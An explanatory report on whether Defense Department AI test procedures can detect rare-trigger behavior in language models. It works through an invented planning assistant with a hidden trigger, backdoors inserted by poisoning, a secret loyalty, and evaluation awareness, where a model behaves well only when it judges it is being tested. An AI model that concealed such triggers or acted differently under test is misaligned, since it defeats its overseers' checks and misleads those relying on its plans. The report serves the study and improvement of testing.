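# Can the Defense Department's AI testing find behavior that appears only under rare triggers?

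## What conditional behavior is, and who tests AI for the Defense Department

The US Department of Defense buys general-purpose AI models from commercial suppliers and uses them for office work, intelligence and military planning. Most are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer or continue whatever text a user gives them. Several offices in the department help test these models, using methods developed for weapons and ordinary software. The department also calls itself the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes that name as a secondary designation under an executive order of September 2025, and Congress has not changed the legal name.

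*Conditional behavior* is behavior that a model shows only when some condition in its input or setting holds. A model can therefore behave well under nearly all conditions and badly under a few. The condition is called the *trigger*, and it may be a phrase, a date, a topic, a kind of user, or a combination of these. If testers never create the trigger, they won't see the behavior, and their results will look the same as those for a model that lacks it.

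Some conditional behavior is there by design, and users know about it. Commercial models commonly refuse certain requests, and the department has made clear that it wants fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes lawsuit records showing that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The department's January 2026 AI strategy also favors models without supplier restrictions on lawful military use, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Refusals are easy to notice because users don't get what they asked for, but it is much harder to notice when a model answers readily and the answer is somewhat worse than it should be.

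### An invented planning assistant

Suppose staff officers at a headquarters use a planning assistant built on a commercial language model. They ask it for fuel estimates, summaries of orders and drafts of movement plans, and its advice is sound except when a request both names a certain official and concerns moving troops. In that case, the assistant drafts a plan that reads as well as any other but would make the units arrive a day late.

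Neither half of this trigger changes the assistant's behavior alone. The assistant writes a good summary of the official's speeches, and it writes a good plan for moving a brigade by rail when the request names no official. A tester could ask general questions about each official on a list, then ask for plans for a list of troop movements without naming anyone, and pass the assistant on both.

This behavior could arise without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its output fits the examples it learns from, and the model can pick up associations in those examples that no one noticed. Perhaps most of the training documents that mention both the official and troop movements came from press coverage of one badly delayed deployment. The late plans would then be an unintended quirk. Since no one would have chosen or hidden the trigger, testers who try enough varied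 requests may find it by chance, although it could still be very rare.

Someone may instead have put the behavior there. A person who can change the training data or train the finished model further could add examples that pair the trigger with late plans, and many more that pair ordinary requests with good plans. Conditional behavior that someone inserts on purpose and conceals is a *backdoor*. Whoever makes a backdoor also chooses the trigger, and has reason to choose one that testers will not think of.

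A *secret loyalty* is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the *principal*. It doesn't have to depend on a fixed phrase. If the principal were a rival of the official in the example, the assistant might delay the official's troops one week, slant a budget summary the next, and later omit an awkward fact from a briefing. The late plans would be only one symptom of the loyalty, so if testers found the combination of name and troop movement and had the supplier train it away, the loyalty itself could remain.

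The assistant might also behave well in tests because they are tests. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. If a model acts differently when it judges a request to be a test, the trigger for its other behavior is the absence of whatever it treats as signs of testing, such as very tidy prompts or made-up place names. The planning assistant might then produce a sound plan for the official's troops in every trial and a late one in real use. More trials of the same sort would help little because they would all carry the same signs. A model could acquire this habit in training without anyone intending it, or a saboteur could build it into a backdoor.

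### How a language model differs from an ordinary program

Ordinary software is mostly *deterministic*, meaning that a program returns the same output when given the same input and the same stored data. If a programmer had written the planning assistant by hand, with the same flaw, the code would contain an instruction that checks whether a request names the official and concerns troops. A reviewer could read that instruction. A coverage tool, which records the parts of a program that a set of tests has run, would mark the special branch for such requests as never run, and a tester could then find out what it was for.

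A language model has no such line to find. Its behavior comes from billions of numbers, called *weights*, and whatever produces the late plans may be spread across many of them. Many testers do *black-box testing*, in which they see only a model's inputs and outputs. *White-box testing* also uses the weights or the *activations*, the intermediate values the model computes while handling a request. White-box access gives a tester more to examine, but extracting a rule from weights is a research problem, whereas reading code is routine.

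Language models also seldom give exactly the same answer twice, because they usually choose each next piece of text partly at random, according to probabilities they compute. Suppose the assistant returns a late plan for only three in ten of the requests that contain its trigger. A tester who happens to use the trigger once has a 70 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. After five independent tries with the trigger, that chance is still about 17 percent (0.7 to the fifth power). Operators can often turn off the random choice, but a small change in wording may still change the answer.

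Testing also depends on what counts as a correct answer. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that governs operational testing, calls for test planning to start early so that it can inform "measurable and testable program requirements". For a payroll program, people can write these requirements as rules that set the pay for each rank and length of service, and a tester compares the output with the rule. A movement plan has no single right answer. Several plans may be acceptable, and a plan that schedules arrival a day late may have sound reasons for it, such as road capacity or crew rest. Someone with experience has to notice the delay and judge whether the plan is acceptable.

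The difference between AI and conventional software here is one of degree. Large conventional programs run to millions of lines that no one person has read, and some of their faults depend on timing and are hard to reproduce. Programmers have also hidden malicious instructions in code. Still, anyone who has the code of a suspect program can look for the instruction responsible.

### The test offices

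The department does two broad kinds of testing. *Developmental testing* takes place while engineers are building a system, to find faults and check the system against its specification. *Operational testing* gives a finished system, or one representative of it, to the people who will use it. The instruction calls for this testing to involve "realistic combat conditions" and "typical military users".

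Developmental testers might check that the planning assistant reads map coordinates and adds up fuel correctly. Operational testers would give it to staff officers in an exercise and see whether the headquarters plans better with it. Under the instruction, scenarios for operational tests come from sources such as the concept of operations and lists of a unit's essential tasks. Those lists would include moving troops, but probably not the name of one official. If the exercise uses invented names for senior people, the trigger cannot occur. The instruction does require testers to include extreme conditions where they are relevant to operations, but a test planner would not consider an official's name in a routine request extreme.

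Responsibility for this work lies with four sets of people.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the adoption of AI in the department and also has much of the responsibility for saying how to test it. It replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022. Under the instruction, its chief issues guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI, and works with the other offices on common tools. GAO describes a federated arrangement in which CDAO provides central guidance on the responsible use of AI and the military services and defense agencies carry it out. CDAO has also sponsored *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave, and *bias bounties*, public contests that reward people for finding biased or harmful outputs.

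The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the *operational test office*) oversees operational testing and reports to the secretary and to Congress. It selects programs whose operational testing it will supervise directly and puts them on a public *oversight list*. It monitors and reviews their testing and reports on it independently, though it has had far fewer staff since cuts in 2025. Programs not on the list can still undergo operational testing, but without this direct supervision.

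A separate office under the under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing. The under secretary adds programs to the same oversight list for developmental testing. The under secretary also approves the developmental test strategy for one class of major programs. For the others, the under secretary independently analyzes the test data and advises the official who decides whether the program goes ahead. CDAO has reported to the same under secretary since August 2025, so only the operational test office, of these three central offices, is outside that chain of command.

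The services do most of the hands-on operational testing. Each military department has an independent operational test agency, such as the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, that plans and conducts the tests and reports directly to the chief of its service.

On November 13, 2026, the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing programs would continue without interruption (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The change followed a presidential order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The renaming altered no regulation and marked no technical advance, according to Vincent (2026) in the trade outlet DefenseScoop (*Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office's redesigned website lists only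 two posts, the chief and the principal deputy, so outsiders can no longer use it to find out who is in charge of testing. Most of the manuals, contests and audits that bear on the office's test work predate the change and use the name CDAO.

### The models in use

Officials at CDAO told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. Many do not involve language models. The best-known, Maven, began in 2017 as a project to identify objects in imagery and video. General-purpose models from commercial suppliers arrived in quantity only in 2025. That year the department announced contracts of up to $200 million each with four companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

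In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant to offer such models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. By July 2026 the portal had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on August 31. The department intends to use its version of ChatGPT for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). That work is similar to the invented assistant's.

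ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. All three models on the portal have clearance for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. The department's impact levels classify the computing environments that store and process its data. They are important for protecting data from leaks and intruders, but they don't assess whether a model gives sound advice about a troop movement. A model with a backdoor could run in a properly secured environment.

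In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to bring their AI onto classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the rocket company SpaceX and a younger AI developer, Reflection. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

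Anthropic was not among the eight. The company had insisted on contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department responded by designating it a supply chain risk. A district judge ruled against the department in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that the department had by then moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other suppliers' models and expected to finish by the end of that month. The department had already moved all the work on the Maven Smart System, the command and intelligence platform that grew out of the 2017 project.

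Michael also compared the replacements, saying that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). These opinions come from everyday use, where a rare trigger would hardly ever occur, so they don't indicate whether a model has one.

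The department now wants several suppliers at once, partly because, in Michael's words, "every month this industry changes". This protects it against dependence on a single company but gives testers more to do, because each model has its own training history and may have its own quirks or backdoors. The planning assistant could keep its name, interface and users while switching to another company's model, and a clean test record from before the switch would be weak evidence about how the assistant behaves afterwards.

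## What the department's test manuals prescribe

Whether testers would find the planning assistant's late plans depends partly on what they look for, and the department's written rules and advice on testing AI are the best public evidence of that. The services and defense agencies must follow the procedures in department manuals, while guidebooks and frameworks only recommend methods. Neither kind of document shows what testers did on a particular program, because a test team may lack the time or staff to follow the rules, or may do more than they require.

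### The manual for operational testing

The most detailed binding rules are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Department of Defense's operational test office (DOT&E) issued in December 2024 for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It is one of five manuals that accompany Instruction 5000.98, the general instruction on operational testing, according to DOT&E's web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. The AI manual concentrates on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answer, such as photographs labeled "tank" or "truck". The office considered this the most mature area for its test procedures.

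The manual doesn't cover the planning assistant, because its rules do "not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types" of AI. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and generative AI covers models that produce text or images, including every language model on GenAI.mil. The operational test office intends to update the manual when procedures for these kinds of AI mature. As of July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 version with no changes.

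Instruction 5000.98 covers the department's systems and services in general, so a program built on a language model may still need operational testing under realistic conditions. Testers have no binding procedure designed for this kind of model, however. The manual touches on the subject once, where it requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits. Its examples include "hallucinations", a term for generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, but it gives no method specific to them.

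The manual's procedures still matter because a program office may borrow them for a language model, and a revised manual would probably build on them. They begin with four kinds of dataset. Developers use *training* data to build the model and *validation* data to tune it. Developers and testers share a *test* dataset so that both measure the finished model in the same way. Only testers hold the *independent test* dataset. It shares no examples with the other three, and testers must not show it to developers.

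Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from fitting the model to them, whether deliberately or by accident. Secrecy protects well against a model that has only memorized its training data, but much less against a backdoor, because a saboteur can choose an unlikely trigger without seeing the questions.

The independent dataset draws on existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defense planning. It must represent real operations, allow for some erroneous inputs, and include examples unlike those in training. Defense planning scenarios describe possible wars, and few would name the official in the example. However, the manual also calls for the dataset to grow over time. Testers could therefore add real requests from staff officers, which would eventually include the official's name.

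Testers also have to define how much testing is enough, and the manual gives two example measures. One is how much the test data differ from the training data. The other compares the *feature interactions*, or combinations of input characteristics, in the test data with those in the real environment. The assistant's trigger is such a combination, so this second measure comes closer than anything else in the manual to exposing the gap. But it works only if someone has already decided to record whether a request names an official. Written requests have no natural list of characteristics to record, unlike images from a known sensor, where the list is fairly short and includes range, angle and weather.

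The manual gives three examples of test techniques from software testing. Combinatorial testing tries combinations of inputs systematically, fuzz testing uses random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing compares the outputs of similar systems. Any of them could produce a request that contains the trigger, and the odds depend on how many tests the team runs and how it chooses them.

The manual also covers *data poisoning*, an attack in which someone manipulates the data used to train or test a model. It is one way to insert a backdoor. The manual requires live fire testing, which examines how well systems survive attack and how well weapons work, to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive a model or extract information from it. These seem to be attacks for testers to try. Testing how well a system would withstand poisoning is useful, but it is different from checking whether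 someone poisoned the model before the department bought it.

The manual's provisions on access would make white-box testing possible. The program manager must make sure that testers get the training data and the model's technical specifications. Test organizations are also supposed to help shape the contract so that the government can obtain the model's architecture, weights and training methods. The government's actual access depends on what the supplier agrees to.

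### The guidebook for developmental testing

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a first release, and it too leaves the testing of generative AI for later. It describes that testing as "still in its infancy as a discipline". The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers, shows no newer edition between February 2025 and April 2026.

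The guidebook's central claim is that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Testers could never try every condition for an aircraft either, so they test a selection and estimate what happens between and beyond those points. This works because an aircraft's performance mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude, and engineers know from physics where it does not, notably near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning model's behavior will change abruptly. Bad results may be scattered throughout normal use instead of at its edges. For example, a model might respond badly to a routine request for a rail move only when the request names a particular official.

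This is a problem for *designed experiments*, the department's usual way of choosing what to test. Testers vary several conditions together according to a plan, so that they can estimate the effect of each one from a modest number of runs. For the planning assistant, the conditions might be the distance, the size of the unit and the weather. The testers then estimate the results for combinations they did not run. According to the guidebook, these methods rely on results changing smoothly as conditions change, so they tend to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are and to miss the worst cases.

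The guidebook's remedy is to measure average and worst-case performance separately. Designed experiments may be adequate for the average. For the worst case, the guidebook recommends sequential red-teaming, in which testers use each result to choose the next test, to find failures "lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". This is sound advice for many faults, but it depends on earlier results showing testers where to look. If a model did slightly worse on requests that came close to the trigger, testers could follow the decline toward it. They can't do this with the assistant, because either half of its trigger alone produces a perfectly good plan.

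The guidebook's discussion of scoring includes a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. Accuracy hides conditional behavior in the same way. If one request in 10,000 contains the assistant's trigger and every other plan is good, the assistant scores at least 99.99 percent. The guidebook also warns that where a system has to work well in very rare events, test data that match the usual mix of conditions will not be sufficient and may even be counterproductive. That warning supports choosing some test conditions for their consequences rather than their frequency, but it doesn't identify which rare events to test.

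The guidebook advises testers to verify that the data are correct, relevant, sufficient and free from poisoning. The tools it describes alongside this advice are summaries and charts, such as histograms, that can reveal outliers, duplicates and formatting errors, but they can miss poisoned examples written to resemble ordinary documents. When the guidebook came out, the department had not yet issued official guidance on how to meet its requirement to verify and validate such data.

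*Formal methods* use mathematics and logic to prove that a system has a certain property for every input in a defined range, so testers don't have to find the input that triggers the behavior. But the methods require a precise statement of the property. For a network that controls a valve, engineers might be able to prove that its output never exceeds a safe limit. For the planning assistant, the property would be something like "no request leads to a plan that arrives later than necessary". Turning "later than necessary" into a formula that applies to any written request would be very hard.

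Model size also limits formal methods. The guidebook's example of success is Neurify, which in 2018 verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 artificial neurons. The guidebook describes that network as orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Formal methods can still check the ordinary software around a model, including programs that prepare its data, but they offer no practical way to prove that a commercial language model lacks a trigger.

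The guidebook also has a chapter on *visibility*, meaning access to information about how a model reaches its decisions. A model may pass a small number of tests by luck, so testers need some assurance that it succeeds for the right reasons. Several of the chapter's methods estimate which parts of an input most influenced the output. One of them, local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME), makes many altered copies of an input, for example by leaving out words, and fits a simple equation to the changes in the output. If a tester ran LIME on a request that contained the assistant's trigger, with the arrival date as the output, the result would probably point to the official's name and the words about moving troops. But the tester would need to have that request already. These methods can help explain a late plan that someone has noticed, but they are much less useful for finding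 the first one.

*Metamorphic testing* seems more promising for the planning assistant. Testers use it when they don't know the right answer but do know how it should change, or stay the same, when they change the question. They could request the same brigade move on behalf of 200 different officials and have a program check that the arrival dates match. This would catch the behavior only if someone had thought that names might matter and the 200 included the official whose name triggers it.

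All this assumes that testers can at least query the model. For systems containing models that the government cannot query separately, let alone examine, the guidebook recommends testing the whole system, with tests aimed at the known weaknesses of machine learning. It also suggests that program offices might invite bids with different levels of disclosure, because a supplier that reveals less may leave the government with more testing to do. The guidebook leaves AI-specific cyber risks to a separate guidebook on cyber testing, which had not yet been published. A binding manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), has since set procedures for cyber testing during development.

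### CDAO's frameworks and toolkit

In May 2024, CDAO (2024) announced four frameworks for planning tests of AI. They cover the model by itself, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and its performance in operations. CDAO's briefing slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), describe the last as representative missions "in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries". CDAO's website also lists software for testers under a program called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability.

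The operational framework, as quoted in the guidebook, says that testing cannot completely cover the conditions a system will meet, and that it may be impossible to work out which conditions are likely to cause failures. CDAO's advice includes more automated testing, attention to unusual cases and to areas where the model had little training data, and a gradual release to selected users. It also recommends continued measurement after release, with thresholds that prompt someone to intervene.

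In its framework on users, CDAO wants testers to measure whether users' trust is *calibrated*, meaning that users rely on a system as much as its performance deserves. Staff officers who had received good plans from the assistant for six months would trust it a great deal. If the tests never included the trigger, its measured performance would also be high, so the officers' trust would look well calibrated. They might then stop checking arrival dates, the check most likely to reveal the problem.

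CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a toolkit of assessments for generative AI projects in December 2024, two days after the operational testing manual took effect. The manual does not cover such projects. The toolkit puts into practice an earlier memorandum on governing generative AI and is meant to help project leaders design, develop and use the technology responsibly. It fills part of the gap, but guidance for a project's own leaders does not replace procedures for independent testers.

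### The planning assistant under these procedures

Suppose a program office applies all these procedures to the planning assistant, although the manual does not require it to do so.

At the contract stage, the office asks the supplier for the training data, the weights and a record of how it trained the model. Nothing at this stage reveals the late plans, but if the supplier refuses and the office buys the model anyway, testers will have only black-box methods and must skip the data checks.

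**Data checks.** Testers with access to the training data could catch the accidental version of the behavior. The guidebook describes "giraffing", in which a model trained on too many pictures of giraffes reports giraffes in pictures that contain none. The assistant's quirk is similar, since most training documents that mention both the official and troop movements describe the same delayed deployment. Testers who examined that combination would see the imbalance, but they would have to pick the combination out of an enormous number of others. A backdoor made from ordinary-looking examples would probably pass these checks.

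In tests of the model, the assistant answers the questions in the shared and independent datasets. It reads maps correctly, calculates fuel and writes sound plans. It fails only if a question happens to contain both halves of the trigger and the scorer notices the lost day.

**Targeted tests.** The test team then compares plans for the same move under different officials' names, which is the best chance of catching the behavior before release. If the assistant delays only three in ten of the plans that contain its trigger, testing each name ten times would miss the delay about 3 percent of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). Testing 200 names would take 2,000 plans, which is feasible because the manual calls for as much test automation as possible. Some plans will arrive a day later for good reasons, so the team would need to repeat suspicious cases. If the team varies only distances, units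 and weather, the assistant will pass without the behavior being found.

In the **operational exercise**, staff officers use the assistant in a realistic scenario while testers observe how well the officers recognize and respond to unexpected behavior. The assistant will very likely pass, because even an exercise that uses real names may include only a few requests about this official. Using real names instead of invented ones would at least make it possible to discover the behavior, with little extra effort.

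In attack testing, a team tries to deceive the assistant, extract information from it and corrupt its data. These tests measure resistance to new attacks, so an assistant with a backdoor already in its weights would pass. A red team instructed to look for hidden triggers might be more likely to find one, but the manual contains no such instruction.

After a model is released, the department's procedures include watching for *drift*, a change in performance as conditions change. One common method compares recent inputs with the training data, but it would not reveal the behavior here because the requests are ordinary. An officer who noticed that several units had arrived late could still report the pattern, and testers could add the requests to the independent dataset. The manual also provides for returning to an earlier version of a model, which helps only if that version lacks the behavior.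 The guidebook discusses runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches to a more dependable system when the model appears unreliable, but the monitor would need a way to detect a bad plan.

Evaluation awareness would weaken nearly all of these steps, and even the comparison of 200 names could show no problem. The manual has no procedure for checking whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. Comparing results from real use with results from testing could expose the difference, and CDAO recommends such monitoring, but to detect drift.

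### The case for the manuals and the planned overhaul

Most failures of AI systems are easier to find than one triggered by a single official's name, and a test based on realistic missions will find many that matter more often. It would therefore be unfair to judge these documents only by a fault designed to escape them. Because testers cannot try everything, the manual has them set the scope of testing by the risk to users and missions. That is a good reason to spend months testing a system that selects targets, but it could justify very little testing of an office assistant, even though the assistant's drafts may feed into decisions about moving troops.

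Involving testers early is probably the strongest part of the approach. Before signing a contract, the government can still choose another supplier, and testers can explain why they need the weights or the training data. The government has much less bargaining power once thousands of people depend on a model. Early testing also gives developers time to correct a fault. But the approach suits commercial language models poorly, because the supplier has usually finished most of the training before the department becomes a customer.

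A reasonable defense of excluding generative AI is that the operational test office had no mature procedures for it in 2024, and binding rules based on unsuitable methods could have given commanders false confidence. That defense has weakened because the department opened GenAI.mil a year after the manual took effect and left the exclusion in place.

The operational test office now plans broader changes. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), Carroll Quade, who was performing the duties of the director, wrote that the office and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" test and evaluation "policy, guidance, and manuals". The office also wants to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from a system's whole life, including early use in the field. It plans to work with industry to build diagnostics into software so that problems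 are found sooner.

Data from real use would help testers find conditional behavior, because real requests contain names and combinations that test writers leave out. Relying more on contractor testing helps in that a supplier knows its model better than anyone else and can run far more tests, but its results are weak evidence against a backdoor that one of its own employees inserted.

Quade's introduction also keeps designed experiments and statistical analysis central, as a way to get the most information from scarce resources. This does not necessarily conflict with the guidebook, which accepts designed experiments for measuring average performance. In missile testing, the missiles are scarce because each test uses one up. With a language model, a tester can send thousands of requests in a day, but experienced people to judge the answers are scarce. A new manual could therefore call for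 many more automated comparisons and reserve the experts for the plans that look odd.

Quade gave no date for the new manuals. In July 2026 the Department of War still listed all five of the operational test office's December 2024 manuals without a change.

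## What a finite set of tests can prove about rare triggers

The operational test office has left generative AI out of its manual until suitable procedures mature. In late 2024, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks and infrastructure, argued in *AI Red Teaming* that most of what testers need already exists. They described AI testing as a branch of software testing and urged evaluators to build on more than four decades of experience.

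Spring and Bawa argue that software has long endangered lives, had to cope with unfamiliar situations and behaved unpredictably, though people often cite these traits as reasons to treat AI as a special case. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. Automatic braking software has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. A flaw in the NGINX web server, revealed in 2021, let an attacker take control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of incoming data.

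The Therac-25 flaw was a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen to run in the wrong order. This is conditional behavior in ordinary software, so it is a fair comparison with AI. The same statistics apply to testing a radiotherapy machine and a language model, and they limit what testing can prove. Software engineers had worked out those limits long before the department started buying language models.

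### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a fraction *p* of ordinary requests to the planning assistant leads to a late plan. If testers draw *n* requests independently from ordinary use, the chance that no plan is late is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one late plan is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, applies the same formula to software such as flight controls.

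Testers who have seen no failures can use the formula to put an upper limit on *p*. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the limit is the failure rate at which *n* tests would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no failures, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

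Doctors use this rule to estimate the risk of complications that have not happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. If the planning assistant produces 1,500 good plans in a row, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 500 ordinary requests leads to a late plan, but they cannot say that none does.

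The formula also gives how many requests testers need. If the trigger arises in one request per million and a late plan always follows, they need about 3 million ordinary requests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one late plan. If a late plan follows only 70 percent of the time, they need about 4.3 million.

| How often the trigger arises | Late plan always follows | Follows 70% of the time | Follows 30% of the time |
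|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 10,000 | 30,000 requests | 43,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.3 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 430 million | 1 billion |

If each of GenAI.mil's almost 1.7 million users sent one request a day, a trigger that occurs in one in a million requests would come up more than once a day on average.

For some software, the required testing would take impractically long. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

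The planning assistant is easier to test because testers can send it requests much faster than a headquarters would. Butler and Finelli recognized this exception for systems that receive few inputs in normal use and that testers can run quickly. Sending 3 million requests to a language model is affordable, but a person or a program also has to judge the answers. If an officer spent two minutes on each plan, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years. A program could compare arrival dates much faster, but if it recognized only half of the late plans, the testers would need twice as many requests.

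A clean record also applies only to the version tested. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, so it is cautious to treat the corrected program as new and start its test record again. For the planning assistant, this would mean starting again whenever the supplier updated the model.

Correcting faults one at a time also brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the common faults first. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of the faults in each product would each appear only about once in 5,000 years. Conventional software therefore also contains many faults that testing is unlikely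 to find. Most of them matter little because they are so rare, unless someone can deliberately create the conditions that trigger them.

### When the bound stops applying

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kind of requests that testers sampled. Littlewood requires test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and notes that engineers have no way to test a program in one environment and calculate its reliability in another. If testers send the assistant 3 million requests that all use invented names, none will contain the official's name. The bound then holds only for requests with invented names, and sending another 3 million of them would not change that.

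The tests also have to be independent. A team might write 1,000 requests and have a program reword each 3,000 times to reach 3 million. If none of the original 1,000 names the official, none of the reworded versions will either.

A saboteur can make the bound irrelevant even if it is correct. Suppose the trigger is an odd phrase that staff officers never use, and the saboteur later puts it in a document that officers are likely to paste into the assistant. Testers who sampled millions of ordinary requests would still be right that such requests almost never lead to late plans. But the danger now depends on how often the saboteur can get the phrase in front of the assistant, which can't be estimated from past use. A trigger that depends on a future date causes a similar problem, since every request before that date lacks it.

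Using real requests partly solves the problem of making tests representative. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations that users had held with an existing model, removed the last answer from each and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders then checked the new answers for misbehavior. This method also removed most signs of testing. A model asked to tell tests from real use classified about 5 percent of both the real and the replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

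Replaying conversations is a form of sampling, so the same arithmetic limits it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare dangers.

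It takes more than one occurrence to recognize an unfamiliar kind of failure. After releasing GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 of its answers to look for new types of misbehavior. Under the simple 3/*n* rule, the limit would be about 1 in 233,000. The team set its threshold at about 1 in 35,000 because it assumed its audit would reliably notice a new type only after ten occurrences and allowed for up to ten new types. Even this threshold holds only if the audit never misses a type that appears ten times.

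The predictions for known kinds of misbehavior were usually close, typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some were far off. The team expected GPT-5.4 to use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the actual figure was 35.2. The study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organizations, so its rates are a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave on requests from a military headquarters. The department could get better estimates by replaying requests from GenAI.mil, if privacy and security rules allow it. When Williams and colleagues used an older public collection of conversations instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

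### Choosing tests instead of sampling them

Testers can choose inputs that are more likely to reveal faults, rather than waiting for ordinary use to produce a trigger. The Department of Defense lists several ways to do this in its manual. Each relies on an assumption about what faults look like.

In a *designed experiment*, testers might vary whether a request for a movement plan names the official and whether the load is troops or supplies. A full design tests all four combinations. Only a request to move troops that names the official produces a late plan, and the testers will see it.

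A full design for ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 combinations. To save effort, testers often run only a fraction of them, assuming that effects requiring many conditions at once are small. The assistant in the two-condition example breaks this assumption because its fault appears only when both conditions occur together. A half-sized design might include one request that names the official and moves supplies, and another that moves troops without naming anyone. The assistant would produce good plans for both, so the test would miss the fault.

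*Combinatorial testing* is designed for faults of this kind. Testers list the factors that might matter and the values each can take, then build a set of tests in which every combination of values for any two factors, or any three or more, appears at least once. The set can be fairly small because each test covers many combinations. This method doesn't require results to change smoothly, but the list must include the relevant factors and values, and the fault must not depend on more factors at once than the tests cover.

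For accidental faults, the second requirement is often easy to meet. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the software failures they examined involved at most about six interacting factors. Tests that cover every six-way combination should therefore catch nearly all such faults, if testers can recognize a wrong result.

Suppose that requests to the assistant have ten factors, such as the official, the kind of unit, the means of transport and the season, with four possible values each. Any six of these factors have 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations of values. One test can contain only one of those combinations, so six-way coverage needs at least 4,096 tests. The ten factors together have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. If the trigger requires a specific value for each factor, only one of these settings will produce a late plan, and 4,096 different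 tests have about a 1 in 256 chance of including it.

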